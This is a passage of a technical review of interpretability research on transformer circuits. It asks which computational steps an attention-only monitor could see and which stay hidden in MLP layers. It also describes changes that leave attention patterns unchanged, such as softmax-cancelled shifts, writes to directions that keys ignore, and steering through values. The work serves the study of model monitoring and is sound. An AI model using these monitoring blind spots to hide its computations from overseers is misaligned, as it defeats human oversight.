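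The failing teachers had components that the student lacked, such as a learned multiplier on each layer's output. When Qin and colleagues added these to the student with random starting values, transfer helped in all four families, even though they made training from scratch slightly worse. How well a teacher's attention located objects in an image didn't predict whether transfer helped. So how useful a pattern is depends partly on the computation around it, which the pattern doesn't show.

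### Whether the altered model works like the original

A model with a fixed attention pattern may do a task differently from the model it replaces. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested this on small transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others gave every token the same constant weight. Both kinds learned to answer perfectly.

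Both kinds of network usually placed the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, according to Zhong and colleagues, the networks with ordinary attention add their angles, 300° and 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This "Clock" method needs multiplication, which varying attention can provide. The networks with constant attention can only average the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, half the correct angle, and an MLP layer can compute the 1 from that. This "Pizza" method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

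The outputs seemed to confirm the difference. The score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the constant-attention network, as the Pizza method predicts, and much less in the ordinary network. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of varying attention and found a sharp transition between the two methods. If they are right, the ordinary networks used varying attention even though the constant-attention networks show that the task doesn't require it.

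Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analysed groups of MLP neurons together instead of one at a time. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what adding the two points produces. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock method doesn't arise naturally in training.

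Their evidence about the early stages is strong because they examined the same trained networks. On this task, replacing attention with constants probably changed the method less than it had seemed from the outputs. Both networks had perfect accuracy, so finding this out required analysing the neurons. Similarly, MixiT's perfect score at adding ten-digit numbers shows that a transformer can add without varying its attention, but a standard transformer might still use its attention to line up the digits.

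## Which steps of known circuits appear in attention

A circuit is the set of heads and MLP layers that carries out one behaviour in a model. Researchers have worked out a few circuits closely enough to go through them step by step and ask what an attention-only monitor would receive at each point. The steps are of three kinds:

- Choosing where to look, which is the query-key computation. The outcome is visible because it is the attention pattern.
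- Moving content, which is the output-value computation. The pattern shows where the content came from and where it went, but not what it was.
- Transforming a token's vector in place, as MLP layers do. No attention pattern records this.

Every attention head assigns weights to positions in the text and moves information from them. Most of the evidence about what a component does comes from patching, in which an experimenter replaces the component's output with its output on a different text and measures how much the model's answer changes.

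### Induction

Suppose a text begins "Lena Fischer arrived early" and later comes to "Lena" again. A model can predict "Fischer" by induction, which continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in small models that had attention layers but no MLP layers, so none of its steps is a transformation in place. It needs two heads in different layers:

1. At "Fischer", a previous-token head attends to "Lena" and writes into the vector at "Fischer" that "Lena" came just before.
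2. At the second "Lena", an induction head's query matches the key at "Fischer", which now contains that information. The head attends to "Fischer" and copies it.

Both attention links are visible and are enough to identify the heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small (an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads) a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Two heads they had already identified by patching were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

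Neither pattern shows the information that joins the two steps. To follow it, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced which earlier heads contributed to the keys, queries and values of later ones. On 100 prompts, previous-token heads were among the contributors to the induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, and to their queries in 36%. This method measures contribution rather than causal effect, but its results agree with what Wang and colleagues found by patching.

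An attention pattern can show where a head attends without showing why. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head uses the vowel sound at the end of one line to find the line break that followed a similar sound earlier, then copies that line break as an ordinary induction head would. The pattern shows the link between the two tokens, but a reader has to guess that rhyme explains it.

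### Indirect object identification

The circuit that Wang and colleagues studied in most detail completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's score for the right name before the softmax was on average 3.56 higher than its score for the repeated name, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

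The table shows 18 of the circuit's 26 heads and omits the eight backups. The last column gives the circuit's score difference after Wang and colleagues replaced a group's outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names.

| Heads | Attention link (visible) | Content moved (not visible) | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 previous-token | "went" to first "John" | "John" came just before | 1.31 |
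| 3 duplicate-token | second "John" to first "John" | where the first "John" was | 0.60 |
| 4 induction | second "John" to "went" | where the first "John" was | 0.97 |
| 4 S-inhibition | last token to second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" | 0.24 |
| 3 name-mover | last token to "Mary" | "Mary" | 2.11 |
| 2 negative name-mover | last token to "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" | 4.07 |

The whole circuit reaches 87% of the full model's score, and its attention links give a fair outline of the method. Name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name, so someone who saw only their patterns could often predict the answer. But negative name movers have similar attention weights and make the name they attend to less likely. Removing these heads raises the score instead of lowering it.

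The S-inhibition heads are a clearer case of hidden content. They put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John", and what they take from there stops the name movers from attending to the first "John". Wang and colleagues thought this content had two parts, one giving the position of the first "John" and the other giving the name itself. To separate them, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both parts pointed to the wrong name. The resulting scores roughly fit

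$$\text{score difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is the same for the name signal (0 if the name is unrelated). With the position reversed and the name right, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. With both reversed the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

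These heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name in both versions of the sentence, so the same attention link can carry information that leads to opposite answers. The reversal becomes visible one step later, when the name mover heads attend to "John" instead.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the score fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over their job. Half of the backup heads attend much as name movers do, but one attends mainly to the first "John" and another to the second.

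Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in their main experiments, so the 87% doesn't measure how much those layers contribute. Knocking out the first MLP layer made the model prefer "John". Knocking out any one of the eleven later layers had little effect, but knocking out all eleven together left a score difference of −1.1. The task therefore needs some transformation within token positions, though nobody has described what it is. Removing eleven layers at once could also break the model in ways that have little to do with names.

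### A pattern that researchers misread

The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads to the token after it, which suggested that both pass on a position. Wang and colleagues expected them to pass on mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". They tested this by adding text at the start of the sentence, which changes every absolute position but not that distance. The score barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

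Later researchers re-examined the circuit with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few components from a long learned list. Each component tends to respond to something a person can recognise. In the output of one attention layer with an induction head, three components mattered most to the answer. Two respond to a repeated word that earlier came just before "and", and the third responds to one that came just after it. The layer's output therefore seemed to encode which side of "and" the name had been on.

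The researchers checked this without using the autoencoders. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of the two attention layers containing induction heads with outputs from sentences that had other names and extra text, both at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name. These sentences kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its score, measured against setting those outputs to zero. It kept about 43% when the only change was to replace "and" with "alongside". If the signal had been distance, changing the names and adding text should have lowered the score more than replacing "and" did.

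The attention patterns had been compatible with both explanations. In "Mary and John went", the induction head attends to "went", and in "John and Mary went" it attends to "and". Both are the token after the first "John", so the pattern looks like ordinary induction. A reader with the text could see which token the head attended to, but only an experiment could show that the signal depended on this token rather than on the distance.

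### Comparing two years

Comparing numbers requires the model to compute an answer, whereas in indirect object identification the answer is already in the text and heads can find and copy it. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", and should continue with a number above 32. It averaged 81.7% on a score that subtracts the total probability of invalid years from that of valid ones.

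The circuit starts with heads that attend from the last token to the start year, "32", and this step is visible in the attention patterns. The heads then move information from "32" to the last token. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the model's final matrix to see which next tokens they favoured, and the top one was "32". On their own, then, these heads push the model towards repeating the start year. The last four MLP layers (8 to 11) do the comparison at the last token, and this step doesn't appear in the attention patterns.

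Hanna and colleagues measured each MLP layer's contribution by giving the layer inputs from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. A layer that performs the comparison then favours years above 01, many of which are wrong for the real sentence. They measured the layer's direct effect on the output separately from its effect through later MLP layers.

| MLP layer | Drop in performance, direct route | Drop in performance, through later MLP layers |
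|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the model's last layer, so it can affect the output only directly, and no attention pattern at this step can reflect what it does.

When only the circuit received the real sentence and everything else received the 01 version, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. In the reverse experiment, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together roughly perform the comparison, though no single neuron does.

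MLP layers had already processed the content before the heads moved it. Chen and colleagues examined which components contribute to the values of the circuit's seven heads at the "32" token. Excluding the model's earliest components, one of MLP layers 1 to 3 was among the top three contributors for six of the seven heads. Attention patterns therefore show the heads moving the content but not the transformations before and after that step.

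The circuit also runs on sentences where it produces the wrong answer. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should predict a number below 32, but it predicts a larger one, and Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit to do so. An attention-only monitor that had learned to recognise year comparisons from these heads would find the expected links here too, even though the model's answer is wrong.

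### Recalling a fact

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" correctly, a model has to recall a fact that isn't in the text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 such statements in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls the fact. They ran the model normally and saved its internal vectors. They then added noise to the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector at a time.

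In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, restoring a single residual-stream vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The paper concludes that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject while processing its name, and that later attention layers move the result to the prompt's last token.

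Meng and colleagues also held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their noisy state, and restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recall the fact. Holding the attention outputs there in their noisy state had no comparable effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same for another model, GPT-J. Early attention at the subject's last token also had a strong effect in GPT-J, probably because it joins the parts of a name, but it was not decisive in the recall itself.

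Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined the same two models and divided the process into three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", they are:

1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at "Music". This is a transformation in place.
2. Attention carries information from "is owned by" to the last token.
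3. Attention carries the answer, "Apple", from "Music" to the last token.

Geva and colleagues examined the vector at the subject's last token by converting it into scores over the vocabulary and taking the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Before any layer had acted on the subject's tokens, the best figure for them averaged 19% in GPT-2. Most of the gain came from the early MLP layers.

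The two attention steps were tested by blocking attention from the last token in several neighbouring layers at once. Blocking it to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking it to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the larger effect in earlier layers. These links are necessary, and they are visible in the attention pattern. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads extracted the answer from the subject's vector, and they often had the mapping from subject to answer in their own parameters. A step that moves information can therefore also transform it, and the attention pattern doesn't show what is moved or how it is transformed.

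Meng and colleagues could also change a fact by editing a single MLP layer, for example making the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. In a test on 10,000 facts, the model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. This shows that an MLP layer can store a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. The edit leaves every attention pattern up to and including the edited layer unchanged, so a monitor using only attention patterns could detect the change only if it affected where later heads attend.

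### Bringing back memorised sequences by swapping MLP weights

A more direct way to find where a model stores something is to swap parts between its earlier and later versions. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, did this with models made of one attention layer followed by an MLP. They trained each model for 40,000 steps on a set of random 100-bit sequences, then for another 40,000 on a new set. By the end, the model had learned the new set and forgotten the old one.

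Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the final model's MLP weights with those from just before the switch, keeping the new attention weights. Without further training, the hybrid recalled the old sequences at better than chance. The attention weights came from a model that no longer remembered those sequences, so the information specific to them must have come from the old MLP. Recall may still have been far from complete, and the sequences were random bits, which have none of the structure of language.

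The models still needed the heads, since those whose attention weights were zero throughout training failed to learn the sequences. In trained models, each head tended to attend to the same few positions whatever the current position, and the patterns for different sequences showed similar stripes. The heads passed on the bits at those positions, which were enough to identify the sequence. A simple classifier identified it with over 80% accuracy from the attention outputs, but with less than 50% from the MLP outputs. However, attention outputs depend on values as well as weights, so the patterns alone would show which positions the heads read, but give little indication of which bits were there or which sequence the model was reciting.

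This division of labour fits the earlier finding that models with constant attention patterns can still memorise a good deal.

### Attribution graphs, which take the pattern as given

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model arrived at an answer by following the content and taking the attention pattern as given. This is almost the opposite of what an attention-only monitor does.

Researchers first train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable. They then run the model on a prompt and hold its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at the values they took. The route from one feature to the next then contains only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. If a feature at token $j$ writes the vector $d$, and a feature at token $i$ responds to the direction $e$, the effect of one on the other through a single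 head is proportional to

$$a_{ij}\,(d\,W_VW_O)\cdot e.$$

Adding up such effects over all the heads and layers between the two features gives the strength of one link in the graph.

In the earlier example of "The capital of Peru is", the graph would show how much "Peru" and "capital" each contributed to activating the neuron, and that the neuron made "Lima" more likely. But it would take the attention weights as given, so it couldn't explain why the head attended to "Peru" rather than "The".

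That omission can be serious. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say in *Progress on Attention*, a report on unfinished work at Anthropic, that in many cases the important question is why the model attended where it did. Their example is a multiple-choice question, where the model must pick one option to attend to: "All of the interesting logic is involved in this choice!" With the pattern held fixed, a graph would show the obvious step, a head copying the letter B from the second option, but not why the model chose that option.

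An attention-only monitor does better on the multiple-choice question, where a heavy attention weight on option B shows that the model is about to give that answer. But it can't show why the model chose B, because the reasons are in the queries and keys. Anthropic has since developed QK attributions, which split an attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that some steps are spread over several heads. They trained a network to imitate an attention layer using features that could each combine the patterns of several heads, and compared it with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The single-head version needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. If steps are spread over several heads, a monitor that examines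 heads one at a time could miss a step even though it receives all the relevant weights.

### The same heads on broader text

Most of the heads described here were named for their behaviour on narrow sets of sentences. HeadVis is a tool for checking such names by showing how a head behaves across a wide range of text. Luger and colleagues used it on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied because it helps to count the characters in a line. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, but also between the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the parts of long words like "interpretability". This head is in an early layer, and its three behaviours were easy to tell apart from the tokens alone.

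Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it was most active contained one. Luger and colleagues think it has a more general role, picking out content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, though they aren't sure that this covers everything it does.

A third head was hard to read even after a controlled experiment. In 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. In ordinary text the rule was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the "a".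 When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Someone with only the words and this head's pattern would have seen strong attention to an apparently irrelevant "a".

Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour across broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The same caution applies to the name movers, which Wang and colleagues identified using 15 sentence templates, and to the year-comparison heads, which Hanna and colleagues identified using one. Suppose a monitor used heavy attention from a name mover to predict that the model was about to write a particular name. It would need testing on ordinary text, where the head may attend to names for other reasons or do something unrelated.

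## When later attention reveals an earlier hidden step

An MLP layer has no attention pattern, but it adds its output to the residual stream, and every later head computes its queries and keys from that stream. If an MLP layer marks one of three options as correct, a later head may attend to that option. This change in attention is an indirect trace of the MLP layer's computation. A monitor that sees only attention patterns depends on such traces to detect anything MLP layers compute.

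### From features to attention scores

The score between two tokens is bilinear in their residual-stream vectors, so doubling either vector doubles the score, and if one vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum too. Suppose both vectors are sums of features, such as "this is a year", with strengths $u_a$ at token $i$ and $w_b$ at token $j$:

$$x_i=\sum_a u_a f_a,\qquad x_j=\sum_b w_b f_b.$$

Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of features:

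$$s_{ij}=\sum_a\sum_b u_a w_b\,M_{ab},\qquad M_{ab}=\frac{(f_aW_Q)\cdot(f_bW_K)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call these terms QK attributions. They find the features with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, and add terms for whatever the autoencoders miss and for the model's biases. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same sum with its bias terms. Researchers use the calculation to find out why an attention pattern arose, but a monitor that sees only attention patterns can't run it, because it requires the residual-stream vectors and the model's parameters.

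For an invented example, take a multiple-choice question about a date, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. At the last token, the features "an answer is due" and "the topic is dates" have strengths 2 and 1. At "1945", the feature "year" has strength 1, and an MLP layer has just added "correct answer" with strength 1. One head's score for this pair of tokens is then:

| Feature at the last token | Feature at "1945" | $M_{ab}$ | Contribution |
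|---|---|---|---|
| an answer is due (2) | correct answer (1) | 1.5 | 3 |
| an answer is due (2) | year (1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| the topic is dates (1) | correct answer (1) | 0 | 0 |
| the topic is dates (1) | year (1) | 1 | 1 |
| | | Total | 5 |

The other two options have the "year" feature but not the "correct answer" feature, so each scores 2. If the head attends only to these three tokens, the softmax gives "1945" a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.045 each. Without the MLP's contribution, all three would score 2 and each would get a third of the attention, so the MLP's effect is visible in this row of the pattern.

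The "year" feature contributes 2 of the 5 points but doesn't affect which option the head picks, because all three options have it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. The method explains a single score, but the attention pattern depends on how scores compare, and they have no automatic way to find the terms that kept a head from attending to other tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) makes a related point using a small trained model, in which the difference between two tokens' scores should break down into a few large terms even when neither score does.

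### Changes that leave no trace

A head's attention can't respond to a feature that its query and key matrices ignore, because $M_{ab}$ is zero for every pair that includes that feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads in each layer share eight sets of 128 key entries, so their keys depend on at most 1,024 of the 4,096 directions in the residual stream. An MLP layer could write along any of the other 3,072 directions at "1945" without changing how much any head in the next layer attends to that token. The change might still affect the queries at "1945", or the keys in a later layer, which reads different directions.

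The other kind of invisible change shifts every score in a row by the same amount. If $c$ is the shift, the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}=a_{ij}.$$

*DISCO* (2025) proves that adding one vector to all of a head's keys leaves its attention pattern unchanged, while adding a vector to the query moves attention towards tokens whose keys have larger dot products with that vector. *Don't Lose Focus* extends this to a vector added to the layer's input at every token, which changes both queries and keys. The pattern then stays the same exactly when the change in the query has the same dot product with every key.

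Suppose an MLP layer marks every token of a text as "French". If the mark only adds the same vector to every key, it shifts all of a query's attention scores equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. If the mark also changes the queries, French text may get a different attention pattern from English. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In those models, a vector added to every key before the rotation no longer shifts all the scores equally, so the mark can affect the pattern even if the queries stay the same.

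Keys within a head differ mostly along a few directions. *Don't Lose Focus* suppressed most of the effect of query steering by removing directions that accounted for only 20% of this variation.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the right option

The invented example is based on a real multiple-choice problem that attribution graphs had left open. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A fairly small set of heads carried the "B" to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores came largely from "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. On the query side, part of what interacted with these features was a constant bias, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Features for a multiple-choice setting strengthened the effect.

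In an experiment, suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the option the model chose. The features therefore affect the answer, at least partly by drawing attention.

How the model computed the "correct answer" features is less clear. The graph pointed to features for 1945 as the end of the war, at the same token, and to features for the question. But the inputs from other tokens ran through parts of the residual stream that the autoencoders did not explain, so the graph could not trace them further. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden result can steer later attention, but not how much of that result an MLP layer produced.

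The trace also reflects what the model treats as correct. If Haiku had wrongly learned that the war ended in 1865, the same heads would probably attend to option C just as strongly. A monitor would need another source to check whether the choice was right.

### Concordance and discordance heads

Some heads in Haiku respond to whether two pieces of information fit together. Kamath and colleagues found them with the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes" to this prompt and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow".

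One set of heads attended from the stated colour back to "banana" when the two agreed, and another set did so when they clashed. The researchers call these concordance heads and discordance heads. "Yellow" in the query with "banana" in the key raised the score in concordance heads and lowered it in discordance heads, and "red" with "banana" did the opposite. Whichever heads attended to "banana" then wrote the corresponding result into the residual stream, either "plausible property" or "discordant statement", and later layers used it to produce "Yes" or "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the stated colour.

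Kamath and colleagues kept the prompt about the yellow banana but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate intervention strengths. Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

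The same heads seem to check sums. In "18+5=23?", the concordance head attends from "23" to "5" more than it would to a wrong number. In "18+6=23?", the discordance head attends more to "6". The relevant feature at "23" was for numbers separated by steps of 5, and again there was no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first.

This case is better for a monitor than the multiple-choice question, where attention follows a judgement already in the residual stream. Here the comparison takes place partly in the product of query and key, so the attention weight directly reflects its outcome. The earlier layers still have to supply the right features, and the evidence comes from a handful of prompts. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to do only this job in other text, and a false statement that the model has learned as fact would presumably look concordant.

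### How many directions the heads use

If a head reads only a few directions for a given purpose, researchers could check in advance whether a hidden step can affect that head. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They multiplied queries by keys that match them on some property, did the same with keys that don't match, and took the difference between the two averages. If nothing else differs between the two cases, this difference isolates the directions the head uses to detect a match.

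Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single direction in these heads' queries and keys. Other heads answer questions such as "Which box is the jam in?" about a preceding list of items and boxes. They can use the item's place in the list, which took two or three directions, or its identity, which took nine or ten. Each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions in this model, so all these subspaces are small.

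To test the subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped only the parts of two tokens' keys that lie along these directions. Swapping along the category directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from the correct item to the other one. For the boxes, swapping both place and identity moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size did almost nothing. The subspaces didn't fully explain the attention scores, so the heads also use features that the method didn't isolate. The method also needs a researcher to name the property first, so an unexpected hidden step could leave a trace along directions that nobody has looked for.

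In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. They then calculate what each earlier head or MLP layer's output to the residual stream contributes through each pair. These contributions add up exactly to the attention score before the softmax. Their program, ACC++, removes the contributions that most affect a chosen attention weight until that weight falls below a threshold. Across three tasks, most of the signals it identified this way used a single pair of directions.

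In one example traced with ACC++, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the trace, MLP layer 17 adds a feature at "is" that makes head 5 of layer 18 attend to "Dallas", and the head moves "Austin" from there to the end of the prompt. The link from "is" to "Dallas" would be visible to a monitor. ACC++ doesn't trace what led the MLP layer to write the feature, and another language model wrote the feature's description, "geographic associations". In Gemma, only 31% of the signals had descriptions that passed a statistical test of whether they fit the texts where the signal was strong.

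### One attention weight, several possible causes

A trace may show that something changed without showing what changed. Kamath and colleagues had Haiku continue a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later comes to "Aunt Mary". Some heads then attend to "Sue", partly because it followed "Mary" earlier and partly because it belongs to an aunt's name. Each reason corresponds to a pair of features. The two pairs add to the attention score independently, and the weight on "Sue" reflects their combined effect.

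Franco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in GPT-2 small's circuit for picking the right name in sentences about Mary and John. One of the name-mover heads helps find the right name whether it comes first or second in the opening clause, but the signals that direct the head point in partly opposite directions for the two orders. When the right name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, that mark would lead to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A monitor would receive a strong link to the right name in both cases.

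Traces can also move between heads. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to alter the keys in roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it and compensate. This redundancy could help a monitor that covers every head, but a monitor limited to a few known heads might miss the trace.

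### Steering a robot without moving its attention

A hidden change can affect behaviour while barely changing common summaries of attention. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that produces a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction. They noticed that its late layers respond less to the object the robot is meant to handle. STAR replaces what each of the last six layers adds to the residual stream with a running average that includes earlier layers' additions, so that more information about the object persists.

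They covered the object in the image and measured how much the internal vector that the model uses to choose movements changed. At layer 18, the relative change was 0.056 in the ordinary model and 0.087 with STAR. Covering background areas of the same size had less effect, so greater sensitivity to damaged images doesn't fully explain the increase. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Most of this gain came from one of the five test sets, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Success fell slightly on three of the others.

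The attention maps from the movement tokens to the image looked alike with and without STAR in layers 13, 16 and 18, and the share of attention on the object was similar in every layer. Someone who used that share to judge whether the robot was taking account of the object would have missed the improvement.

This is good evidence that a simple measure misses the change, but weaker evidence that the change left no trace. Similar-looking maps and a single total can hide small shifts in individual heads, and Zhao and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the full patterns. STAR also acts late, and the first layer it alters computes its attention before STAR changes that layer's output, so in any one pass only the attention in the five layers after it can change.

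Steering can also work almost entirely through attention patterns. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. On a task that takes eight hops through a graph, a looped model called Ouro answered 251 of 256 questions correctly when its hidden states were steered and none without steering. Copying only the steered attention patterns into the unsteered model gave 248 correct answers, and copying only the values gave none. In a smaller model on a one-hop task, copying the patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, which was only part of the effect of steering.

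Refusal steering, by contrast, worked mostly through values. When Cheng and colleagues ranked the connections through which their refusal vector acts, almost none of the top ones led into queries or keys. A plausible reason is that following links in a graph consists of choosing where to attend next, whereas a tendency to refuse can change the model's output without changing which words it attends to.

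### Made-up entities in Gemma 2 2B

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of the same small Gemma model 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 on, a residual-stream probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model often made up an answer anyway.

To find out which layers write this signal, they measured each layer's output along a direction built from the model's output matrix. They took the vectors for words that tend to open a cautious answer, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted those for words that open a confident one, such as "The". Over all layers, the MLP outputs moved invented entities 42.3 units further along this direction than real ones, about 5.7 times the 7.5 units from the attention outputs. Much of the MLP contribution came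 late, with layers 18 to 25 each adding roughly 5 to 7 units.

With all attention outputs deleted from layer 17 onward, the model still answered 95% of the real questions, down from 100%. Refusals on invented entities rose from 60% to 75%, a difference of three questions if the test used the paper's set of 20 invented entities, which has the same starting rate. Deleting attention from layer 13 onward destroyed the model's answers.

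The 5.7 measures attention outputs, which mix patterns with values, so it doesn't show that an attention-only monitor would get little from these questions. A head could attend twice as strongly to "Norlandia" as to "France" and still add nothing along the chosen direction. The MLP layers' lead might also be different along a second direction, which Galeone and colleagues built from the model's activations. It separated the groups about as well and was nearly at right angles to the first.

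*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found that certain heads in Gemma 2 2B attend more from the last token to a name when the model recognizes the person or thing named. Two clear cases are head 5 of layer 18, apparently the same head that retrieved "Austin", and head 3 of layer 20. When the researchers added features for "known entity" or "unknown entity" to the residual stream at the name, attention to the name changed. Similar experiments also changed attention in upper-layer heads of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though the "unknown" features had a weaker effect in the 9B model.

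Both of those Gemma heads are in the layers whose attention outputs Galeone and colleagues could delete with little harm. The findings are compatible, since a head may attend less to a name because earlier layers didn't recognise it, even if removing the head wouldn't change how often the model refuses or invents an answer. A monitor can use this drop in attention whether or not the head affects the answer.

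### When to expect a trace

Later attention is most likely to reveal a hidden step when the model uses the step's result to choose which tokens to attend to. For example, later heads can attend to an option that an earlier step marked as correct, or shift their attention after an earlier step recognises a name. But if an MLP layer counts the items in a list and later MLP layers turn the count into the word "seven", no head needs to attend anywhere new, and the count may leave no useful trace in the attention patterns. GPT-2 small's comparison of two years looks like such a case.

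The depth of a step also matters, because a step in an early layer can affect the queries and keys of many later heads, while a step in the last layer comes too late to affect any attention pattern before the model picks its next token. In Gemma, the MLP contributions in layers 18 to 25 had fewer and fewer later layers whose attention they could affect, and the contribution in layer 25, the last layer, had none.

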